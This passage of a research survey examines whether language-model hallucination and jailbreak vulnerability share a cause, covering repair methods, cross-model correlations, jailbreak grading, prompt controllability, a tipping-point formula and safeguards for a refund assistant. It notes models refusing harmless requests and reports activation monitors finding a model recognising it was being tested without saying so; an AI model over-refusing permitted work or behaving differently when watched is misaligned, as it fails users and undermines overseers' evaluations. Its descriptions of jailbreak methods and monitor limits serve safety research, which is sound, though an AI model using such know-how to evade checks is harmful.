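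Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to protect refusal during fine-tuning. They identified internal features linked to refusal but not to hallucination, then removed the part of each training update that would change those features. For example, if an update is (3, 4) and only the second number affects refusal, they apply (3, 0) instead.

They tested this by training Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions. Standard fine-tuning with a small add-on raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%, while the protected version ended at 0.6%. When they added harmful examples equal to a tenth of the training data, attack success rose to 55.2% with standard fine-tuning and 4.0% with protection. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left it at 40.0%, so most of the reduction came from choosing the right features. The protected models also scored slightly higher than the original on the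 multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, at 36.5 and 37.8 compared with 34.8.

Truthfulness and safety can therefore improve together, at least by a little. But these gains of 2–3 points came from training on common-sense questions, and the researchers didn't combine the protection with their truthfulness steering. It remains unclear whether steering could make a model much more truthful while it still refuses harmful requests.

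### One method, two regulators

*ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair both failures with the same method. The paper argues that hallucinations and unsafe answers both come from "representational misalignment", meaning a gap between a model's activations and those of a better-behaved reference. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a regulator, a small network with about 33 million weights, which rewrites the activations at one layer.

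Training a regulator starts with two sets of activations, the model's usual ones and a set to imitate. For truthfulness, the second set comes from the same model when the prompt contains the right answer. For safety, it comes from a version of the model that its developers trained to refuse. Probes then find the layer where the two sets are easiest to tell apart.

At that layer, the regulator learns to turn the usual activations into ones like the second set. A second network learns to distinguish the regulator's output from real activations in that set, while the regulator learns to produce output that the network can't distinguish from them. A penalty also keeps the regulator's output close to the activations it should imitate. Once trained, the regulator works on new questions without being given the answers.

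The table shows results for two of the models. The safety figures are for the version of the regulator that also learned from examples of refusals and jailbreaks.

| | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct: before → after | 13.8% → 47.0% | 21.0% → 26.9% |
| TriviaQA, correct: before → after | 12.6% → 46.7% | 10.1% → 49.2% |
| AdvBench, attack success: before → after | 84.0% → 46.0% | 43.8% → 27.1% |
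| AdvBench, attack success: developers' safety-trained version | 0.2% | 12.3% |

Most of the accuracy gains are large. Attack success also fell, but the models tested were base models with no safety training, and the developers' own safety-trained versions were much harder to attack on AdvBench.

The attack success figures probably understate how well the regulator works. Dasgupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 200 standard refusal phrases. They also had a language model judge whether each reply was a "soft refusal", which declines indirectly or by explaining the harm. For LLaMA-2-7B on AdvBench, attack success was 46% and the soft refusal rate was 80%. The two sum to 126%, so at least 26% of the replies counted as both a successful attack and a soft refusal.

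Dasgupta and colleagues trained separate regulators for truth and for safety, so their results don't show that the two failures share a cause. The regulators often still worked on questions from a different test than the one they were trained on. One trained on another set of factual questions got 50.3% on TruthfulQA, slightly more than the one trained on TruthfulQA itself. But they report no test of a truth regulator on harmful requests or of a safety regulator on factual questions.

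The same method could presumably train a regulator to make a chatbot's replies more formal, but nobody would conclude that informality and hallucination have the same cause. "Representational misalignment" is too broad a term to settle whether two failures share a cause, since almost any change in behaviour involves some change in activations. The missing test would take little computing time, since training a safety regulator on one set of 100 harmful requests took two to five minutes on a single graphics card.

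### Declining more and releasing more

These experiments may conflict partly because the repairs change a model's willingness to answer in different ways. A repair that makes a model decline more often should replace some false answers with "I don't know" and some harmful answers with refusals, so it might help with both problems. Other repairs can produce more correct answers by making a model share more of the information it learned in training, but that may include information it was later trained to withhold for safety.

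Suppose a model receives 100 factual questions and 100 harmful requests. These invented figures show how the two kinds of repair could affect it:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 50 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Declines more | 45 | 10 | 45 | 2 |
| Releases more | 65 | 30 | 5 | 40 |

Which repair seems to make a model more truthful depends on how truthfulness is measured, as with benchmarks that reward guessing. The model that gives the most answers has the most correct ones and also the most false ones.

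Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness as giving correct answers while withholding as little harmless information as possible, so their definition favours disclosing information. One of their examples shows the risk. The original model refused a loaded question about race and crime, while the "truthful" version answered with six crime rates, which the paper presents as factual context. In all six, the digits before the decimal point end in 44, as in 3,444.6 and 1,344.9. Six real rates would almost never share that pattern, so the model very probably made them up.

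Their main result fits this explanation, since the steered model answered harmful requests it had previously refused. However, they don't report how often the model declined TruthfulQA questions before and after steering, so the higher score might reflect fewer refusals or better answers to questions the model was already answering.

Declining to answer more often explains the results from Jin and colleagues less well. OPERA raised LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers from 19.6% to 42.8%, and declining can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. The repair must have helped the model interpret the images, so its effect on jailbreaks needs some other explanation, such as interference with attacks that work through images.

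Son and colleagues provide better evidence that declining more often can help with both problems. They found that training on one kind of refusal also increased the other. But their results suggest that declining more often is useful only if the model declines the right questions.

Refusing fewer harmless requests doesn't have to make a model less safe. *FalseReject* (2025) presents a set of training examples that teach models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B was harder to jailbreak with four kinds of attack, and overall the trained models resisted attacks at least as well as before. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reduced mistaken refusals by leaving the explicit statement of refusal out of the responses used for safety training. Safety on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts stayed about the same.

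The steering in *Steering Externalities* was also meant to stop models refusing harmless requests, but it made jailbreaks easier. The results probably differ because the steering pushed the model in the same direction on every prompt, while training examples can teach it which requests to answer. If so, it matters most whether a repair improves the model's judgement about when to answer or just changes how readily it answers everything.

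The truth regulator that Dasgupta and colleagues built would be a good test of this. It is designed to bring out knowledge when a model has the right answer internally but fails to give it. If it acts equally on all prompts, attaching it to a safety-trained model should make that model easier to jailbreak. If it has learned to act only when an ordinary question needs a better answer, the attack success rate should stay low.

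## Do the two failures rise and fall together across models?

Repair experiments change one model at a time. Comparing many models is another way to look for a common cause. If the cause is stronger in some models than in others, the models that hallucinate most should usually also be the easiest to jailbreak. A cause that affected all models equally wouldn't produce this correlation, so its absence wouldn't rule out a common cause.

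Most of the research uses a rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order in which two tests place the same models. For *n* models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for truthfulness and 2, 1, 4, 3 for resisting jailbreaks. Each d² is 1, so ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

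General capability can create a correlation between factual accuracy and jailbreak resistance, or hide one. A developer that can afford to build a very capable model can usually also afford more safety training, so its models may do well on both tests. But a more capable model can also comply with disguised requests that a weaker one can't decode, as GPT-4 did, which would push the two scores in opposite directions.

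### Capability and safety scores in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests follow capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, put them on a common scale, and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. Each model's capability score was its value on this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores.

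The table shows the rank correlation between this score and some of the safety tests. Higher scores on these tests mean more truthful or safer behaviour.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.43 |
| Resisting jailbreaks found by an automated token search | −0.28 |

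More capable models did much better on TruthfulQA and somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA mostly measures capability, while jailbreak tests measure something else. As an example of how closely two tests of the same skill can correlate, they cite the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, which have a correlation of about 0.82.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, matters for knowledge refusals because a model has to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Their results for calibration depend on the formula used. A measure based on the typical gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96.

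The Brier score averages the squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.09 and 0.24 on a simple version of the Brier score, where lower is better.

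Ren and colleagues don't report how TruthfulQA scores correlate with jailbreak resistance, but their figures limit the possible answers. If two tests have correlations *a* and *b* with capability across the same models, the correlation between the two tests must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For TruthfulQA and the jailbreaks written by a language model, this gives a range from −0.88 to +0.18. The upper limits for the other two kinds of jailbreak are +0.30 and +0.33. So a good TruthfulQA score can't have been a strong sign that a model in this group would resist jailbreaks.

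Capability could still mask a common cause. At the upper end of each range, the two tests would agree perfectly after adjustment for capability. TruthfulQA also covers only one kind of false answer, and these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a small sample can easily mislead. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks itself.

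Across 18 models, how well a model recognised harmless records as harmless had almost no correlation with how well it did on AgentHarm (+0.02). With only seven models, there had seemed to be a trade-off between the two, with a correlation of −0.64.

Chance alone can produce a swing of this size. If two tests are unrelated, the correlation in a random sample of *n* models has a standard deviation of

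1 / √(n − 1)

The correlation is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The correlation for all 18 was also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so 18 models provide less evidence than 18 independent cases would.

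The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Wang and colleagues also looked for a common factor, a single underlying quality that would help explain scores on three of the safety benchmarks and two knowledge tests. No factor passed the standard check they used, which requires a factor to explain more variation than one would expect from random data of the same size.

This doesn't rule out a common factor. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.62 or higher. But 18 models are enough to show that one benchmark can't replace another for ranking these models. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, yet it classified only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm also gives credit for failing at a harmful task, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent.

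None of these benchmarks measures hallucination. The study's closest comparison is between models' knowledge scores and their resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test. The correlation was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). This differs from the negative correlations Ren and colleagues found, perhaps because the models and attacks were different. Knowledge scores are a poor substitute for hallucination rates, since a model with a high score may still guess whenever it lacks the answer.

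By contrast, AgentHarm scores and jailbreak resistance were correlated at +0.72 across 19 models, after adjustment for knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that a study of this size would probably detect a relationship between hallucination and jailbreaks if it were equally strong.

Models with similar knowledge scores often differed greatly in safety. Among the more knowledgeable models, jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choices about safety training may explain much of this variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing only the safety data in small models with the same main training data cut their average vulnerability from 0.49 to 0.25. In a comparison of different companies' models, such choices could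 hide the effect of a common cause of factual errors and jailbreaks.

### Models tested for both failures

Phare, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, comes closest to a direct comparison. Its original version tested 17 models for hallucination, bias and harmful content (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025, *Phare*). In July 2025, Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* listed three component scores for each of 17 models. The components appear to be hallucination, harm and bias, in that order. If so, the rank correlation between resisting hallucination and resisting harmful requests is +0.66.

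Anthropic's three models, which did well on both tests, account for a good part of this correlation. Without them, it falls to +0.41. If the tests were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about one time in seven with the remaining 14 models. These figures don't show whether the models that hallucinated less were harder to jailbreak, because Phare tests jailbreaks separately from harmful content.

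Giskard added jailbreaks to its Phare benchmark in December 2025. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that all of Anthropic's models scored above 75% for jailbreak resistance, while all of Google's except Gemini 3 Pro scored below 50%. Yet on the July leaderboard, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored almost the same for hallucination resistance, at 86.4% and 86.3%. Gemini 3 Pro resisted jailbreaks better than Google's other models, but it resisted hallucination little or no better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. These cases suggest that a developer can reduce one failure without reducing the other.

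Berenstein is less clear about the role of capability. The article says that less capable models are better at resisting jailbreaks that encode a request, probably because they can't decode it, but elsewhere that more capable models are safer against the same kind of attack. It doesn't give a correlation between hallucination and jailbreak resistance.

In one study, models tended to be safer in languages where they were more accurate. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested several models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.70 between general accuracy in a language and the rate of unsafe responses. A shortage of training text in some languages could cause both problems, by leaving a model with fewer facts and less practice at recognising harmful requests. But there were exceptions, such as English, which was the safest language for the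 open models but among the least safe for Claude Sonnet.

Recent jailbreak figures are hard to match with hallucination rates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its methods would probably cost more than $14,000. Britain's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch, so even these results depend on the attacker.

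The hallucination rates that companies report for their own models may not be comparable. The leaders in Artificial Analysis's autumn results were newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Four models would be too few anyway, because two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order one time in 24.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* cover more models, but each monthly table lists only the ten best. In August 2026, those ten models' scores for resisting common attacks ranged from 89.8 to 98.0 out of 100, which leaves little variation to compare with other measures. The scores can also change a lot from month to month. Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 91 in May to 73 in June. The model's published weights don't change, so the most likely explanation is that the test changed.

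Giskard may already have the data to test properly whether hallucination and jailbreak rates correlate across models. Its *Choosing safer LLMs*, an announcement for a July 2026 event, mentions results for 71 models, including GPT-5.5. With 71 independent models, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.33. The chance would be lower in practice because many of the models come from the same developers. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

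### When a jailbreak is also a hallucination

Anyone running such a test would also have to decide whether to count false or useless answers as successful jailbreaks. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argue that many reported jailbreaks are such answers. Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, first checks whether a reply breaks the rules, then whether it is coherent and relevant. Where possible, it also compares the reply with expert reference answers or runs any code in an isolated environment.

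Human experts judged 200 replies, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of three automatic graders. The first two graders in the table come from earlier benchmarks.

| Grader | Replies counted as jailbreaks | Of these, not real jailbreaks according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95 | 55 |
| HarmBench | 110 | 40 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 11 |

More than a third of the jailbreaks that HarmBench's grader counted were false alarms. BabyBLUE produced far fewer false alarms but missed 22 real jailbreaks, while HarmBench missed 20.

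The choice of grader can change a model's measured attack success rate severalfold. Under one automated attack, the rate for LLaMA2-7B-chat was 51% with AdvBench's grader, 28% with HarmBench's and 9% with BabyBLUE. Not all of the difference comes from false statements, because Mei and colleagues also count replies that drift off topic or argue against the harmful request as "hallucination".

Someone estimating danger should exclude replies whose instructions wouldn't work, but someone studying safety refusals should include them, because the model tried to give dangerous instructions instead of refusing.

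Counting a jailbreak as successful only when the harmful answer is correct can also hide a common cause of the two failures. Suppose two models each comply with 50 out of 100 harmful requests. One answers correctly 90% of the time and the other 50%, so they produce 45 and 25 correct harmful answers. The less accurate model seems nearly twice as safe, although both complied equally often.

### The jailbreak tax

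A jailbreak can itself make a model less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared those answers with the original model's:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

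The tax counts only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of a set of school maths problems right. One attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewords the request, had a tax of 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. The highest tax in any experiment was 92%.

Some attacks barely reduce accuracy. For example, adding an instruction that cancelled the ban on answering got past the refusal with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that removing a refusal doesn't by itself make a model state falsehoods, and that the loss of accuracy under other attacks comes from how they change the request. However, the researchers had added that refusal only for the experiment, so the result might be different for models with real safety training.

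Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with its own safety training, by rewording maths problems so that they seemed to concern harmful activities. Some attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. Across the experiments, an attack's success rate showed no clear relationship to how much it reduced accuracy. The reduction was no smaller in larger Llama models than in smaller ones.

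That last result has changed with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. Under the strongest attack, Opus lost about 2%.

Much of the difference came from the 19 attacks, out of 28, that hide a request in a code. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, so they couldn't answer it correctly. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Their results also mean that counting only useful harmful answers makes weaker models, which tend to know fewer facts, look safer in comparisons across models.

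### Scoring well by declining everything

A model that declines everything scores perfectly on both tests, and differences in caution between models can produce a correlation. Suppose three models have the same knowledge and the same safety training, but one declines no extra requests, another declines a random half, and the last declines everything:

| Extra requests declined | False answers to ordinary questions | Harmful requests answered |
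|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Factual errors and jailbreaks are perfectly correlated across the models, though no model is better than the others at identifying harmful requests or gaps in its knowledge.

Wang and colleagues found a benchmark that rewards a similar strategy. On R-Judge's headline measure, a program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Recognising harmless records does not directly raise the score.

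They also used harmless requests that look dangerous to check whether indiscriminate refusal explained the AgentHarm scores. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these requests, but across 17 models, the correlation between such refusals and AgentHarm safety was −0.01 after they adjusted for knowledge. A study of hallucination and jailbreaks would need a similar check, and would also need to count the answerable factual questions each model declines.

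## Can failures be predicted, and a product kept within its bounds?

A company that has chosen a model by its benchmark scores still has to make it work properly in its own product. *Control* means that a given instruction reliably produces the intended behaviour. *Predictability* means that someone can say beforehand when the model will fail. *Containment* means that failures stay within the product's bounds.

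A company can have control, predictability or containment without the other two. Suppose an assistant follows its instructions 9,999 times out of 10,000, but nobody knows what triggers the remaining failure or how much damage it could do. The company has good control, but no predictability or containment.

A failure can also be predictable but hard to prevent. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of January 2025 on simple questions. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Anyone who knew this could predict the mistake, but the models still made it. Nobody had spotted the pattern earlier, partly because researchers tend to abandon a benchmark once models score 90–95% and blame the remaining errors on faulty questions.

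The small British shop's bot offered an 80% discount, but the shop's owner says the discount code didn't work. If that is right, the shop had containment without the other two.

### What a prompt can make a model do

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, as an autopilot steers a plane. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models. They call an output *reachable* from a starting text if some prompt makes the model produce it. With x₀ for the starting text and *U* for the set of allowed prompts,

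reachable set R(x₀) = all outputs *y* such that some prompt *u* in *U* makes the model produce *y* from x₀

Researchers took starting texts from Wikipedia and picked a target token for each. A program searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token. When the target was the token that came next in the article, the program found such a prompt at least 97% of the time across three open models. When the target was among the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

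A failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists, so these figures may understate what is reachable. But each target was a single token, and steering a whole answer is harder. The results show that adding a few words to a prompt can produce an output that was very unlikely without them.

This helps both operators and attackers. Bhargava and colleagues used a type of search that other researchers first developed to improve models' answers and later adapted to find jailbreaks. The search looks for a prompt that produces a target answer, whether that answer is correct or forbidden.

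*Taming AI Bots* (2023) argues that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with a probability above zero, but calls the model controllable only if, for any chosen meaning, some prompt produces it almost every time. A small chance of success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but an operator needs the right behaviour nearly every time.

The operator also writes only part of the model's input, and the customer writes the rest. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to refuse refunds after 30 days. The assistant has to follow that rule no matter what the customer types next. If x₀ is the shop's instructions and *U* is every message a customer could send, the shop wants R(x₀) to contain no forbidden output, which means a worst-case error of zero. If prompts can steer a model to any output, it fails this test, because the customer can write those prompts.

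Even simple properties can be hard to control. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to write stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model how formal the story was and what they had asked for. They counted a level of formality as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of conversation openings.

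Without examples in the first request, none of the models could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included both the target and the result.

A model can be controllable in this sense and still not do what a user asks. The definition requires only that some request leads to each level of formality, even if that request is for a different level. The 14-billion-weight version of Qwen missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, while choosing levels at random would miss by about 0.33. Larger models generally did better, so the leading models of 2026 may well do this task easily.

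The statistical guarantees of Cheng and colleagues' method apply only to the kinds of prompt and opening that the tester sampled, so they don't cover a customer who writes something quite different.

### A formula for when a conversation turns bad

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) presents a formula that predicts when a model will switch from acceptable to undesirable output. The formula represents acceptable output by a point B in the model's activation space and undesirable output by a point D, each the average activation for six example phrases. The pieces of the conversation so far are points P₁, P₂ and so on.

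The formula compares points by their dot product, which multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results. For example, (1, 2)·(3, 4) is 3 + 8, or 11. The dot product is large when two points lie in the same direction and far from the origin. In the theory, the model mixes the text so far, giving more weight to the parts that attract more attention, and produces whichever of B or D has the larger dot product with the mixture. The number of acceptable outputs before the first undesirable one is

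n* = [sum over all pieces *i* of (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) × e^(Pᵢ·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up, where *T* is a constant that depends on the model's design. The top line measures how strongly the conversation favours B. If it is negative, the output is undesirable from the start. The bottom line measures how much each acceptable output adds to the pull of D. This pull exists only if B·D is greater than B·B, for instance because D lies in nearly the same direction as B but farther out. Otherwise, acceptable output can continue indefinitely.

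Johnson and Huo give an example in two dimensions, with B at (0.8, 0) and D at (0.9, 0.5). The conversation has two pieces at (0.4, −0.3) and two at (0.2, 0.2). With *T* equal to 1, the formula gives 0.14, which rounds up to one acceptable output before the switch. Moving the second pair to (−0.2, −0.2), away from D, raises the result to 3.3, which rounds up to four. An operator could in principle delay the switch by adding suitable text to the conversation.

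The order of questions can also affect a model's replies. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a test in which GPT-2, a basic model from 2019, answered questions about vaccines, hurting others and self-harm. The replies were all acceptable when the vaccine question came first, but concerning when it came last. The formula's sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the order of the questions can change the result only through the replies the model adds along the way.

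Johnson and Huo keep the formula this short by treating the whole model as a single attention head and leaving out the signals that mark each token's position. They also assume that one acceptable and one undesirable kind of output dominate. Using the formula requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

They tested whether the formula could predict if undesirable output would come immediately or later, using six small open models with 124 to 410 million weights. It was right in 15 of 16 clear cases, and in 16 of 18 when they included two borderline ones. But always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13 of the 18. If two equally good methods differed on just three cases, the same method would be right on all three one time in four, so the formula's lead could easily be luck.

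The test was also easier than it sounds. Before predicting, the software lets the model generate one token and checks whether the text now favours D. The main outcome measure uses much the same check, so if the model switches immediately, the software has already partly measured the outcome it is predicting.

Johnson and Huo therefore also had a language model and human readers judge the meaning of the generated sentences. In 16 of 18 cases, these judgements agreed with the token-based measure on whether undesirable output appeared. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which is geometrically close to the false claim.

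Another paper by Huo and Johnson, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (July 2026), extends the theory to models with many layers. It reports correct predictions in 19 of 21 cases on seven models, the largest with 12 billion weights. Press accounts of the October paper also mention seven models but differ on the score. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 of 19, while Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* gives 19 of 21.

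Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that the formula had been tested only on old, basic models. Johnson replied that these models have the same basic mechanical design as the leading systems. The shared design makes it plausible that the mechanism exists in newer models, but not that it still determines their behavior after safety training. Johnson and Huo accept that training could move B and D far enough apart to prevent a switch for a particular subject.

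They couldn't apply the formula to ChatGPT because they had no access to its activations, so they cite a study in which GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 53% of 1,200 high-risk prompts. The rate varied by topic, and the harm grew worse over a conversation. Those patterns are consistent with the formula, but also with many other explanations.

### One formula for false and harmful output?

The definition of "bad" has varied between papers. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) used it to mean plausible output that was misleading or wrong. Huo and Johnson now include correct but harmful output, as well as repetitive and off-topic text. Whoever applies the formula decides what counts as bad by choosing the phrases that define D.

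The formula treats false and harmful output as mathematically the same kind of thing, but that doesn't mean they have the same cause. Suppose D in the two-dimensional example stands for false output, and a second point at (0.5, 0.2) stands for harmful output. B's dot product with the second point is 0.40, which is less than B·B (0.64), so the formula predicts that the conversation will turn false after one acceptable output but never turn harmful. To support a common cause, Johnson and Huo would have to show that conversations that approach one kind of output also tend to approach the other, and they don't report such a test.

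The formula may also work better for some failures than others. In activation space, a conversation about self-harm is probably far from one about therapy. But "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 60 days to return it" are probably very close together, even though only one of them is the shop's policy.

Other signals predict a model's behavior less far in advance. The margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured predicts whether a model will answer or decline, but only just before it replies.

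### Monitors that read activations

A developer can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why this has become more urgent at Anthropic. Many safety checks read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

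One of Anthropic's tools turns activations into ordinary English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that the tool has two parts, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool's descriptions showed signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of those evaluations, the model's output almost never mentioned this. The descriptions may be inaccurate, because training rewards them only for how well the activation can be rebuilt from them.

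According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

A monitor can detect only what the activations contain, so it may catch some jailbreaks and factual errors but miss others. It might catch a model complying with a request that its activations represent as harmful, or guessing when they represent uncertainty. It would be less likely to catch a wrong date that the model learned as fact. It could also be late to detect a disguised request, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer before recognising the danger.

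### Keeping a refund assistant within its bounds

Keeping a product within its bounds depends less on the model than predicting its failures does. For example, an online shop might give refunds within 30 days of delivery and use an assistant that can both answer questions about refunds and issue them. The assistant might tell an honest customer that the limit is 60 days, or a dishonest customer might persuade it to refund an order that doesn't qualify.

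The shop could start with retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in approved documents and adds them to the prompt. This helps with facts the model never learned or that have changed since training. Retrieval controls which documents the model receives, but doesn't guarantee that the model will use them correctly. It also does little against a customer who tries to argue the assistant out of the policy.

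Retrieval can also supply the wrong passages. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, some with faulty evidence. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o-mini picked an answer all ten times instead of declining. A shop could cause this kind of error by leaving last year's refund policy on its website. When the passage was on topic but lacked the answer, the model made one up three times out of ten.

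The next safeguard is to check an answer before the customer sees it. Hintsanen's design does this with a gate that withholds answers for lack of support. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 on three measures:

- *A*, how often the model gives the same answer when asked three times
- *P*, how similar its answer is when the question is reworded
- *C*, the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied documents

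It then calculates

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and blocks the answer if the deficit is above 0.55. An answer with scores of 0.33, 0.3 and 0.1 has a deficit of 0.76, so the gate blocks it. Hintsanen compared the gate with simply instructing the model to decline when it lacked evidence. The table shows how often each model answered wrongly or when it should have declined.

| Safeguard | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
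|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Instruction | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Hintsanen concludes that the best results required both safeguards, but the instruction alone did just as well for the two newer models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate prevented one more error in 50 questions. The gate made a bigger difference in a separate test of 100 questions without documents, where the model was supposed to decline every time. GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62 times with the instruction and 100 times with the gate, but a gate that blocked every question would also have scored 100.

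The gate did worst on contradictory sources, where it let through 70% of the GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answers it should have blocked. It measures consistency and shared wording, and a false answer can have both. Suppose the assistant finds the old policy and says "60 days" every time, with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The deficit is only 0.2, so the false answer passes.

It can stop some false answers that prompts provoke. When prompts demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question, it cut GPT-4o-mini's made-up answers from 50% to 10%. But it doesn't check whether an answer is permitted, and a model can consistently give a forbidden one. For exact facts such as dates, the shop could instead use ordinary software to calculate the deadline from the delivery date and block any reply that gives a different deadline. That check is as reliable as the order records and the software that finds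 dates in the reply.

Classifiers are more directly useful against jailbreaks than against factual errors. One can screen the customer's message for attempts to override the rules. Another can screen the reply for forbidden content, and may catch an attack that looked harmless in the message. Neither will usually detect a polite false statement about the refund deadline unless it can compare the statement with the policy.

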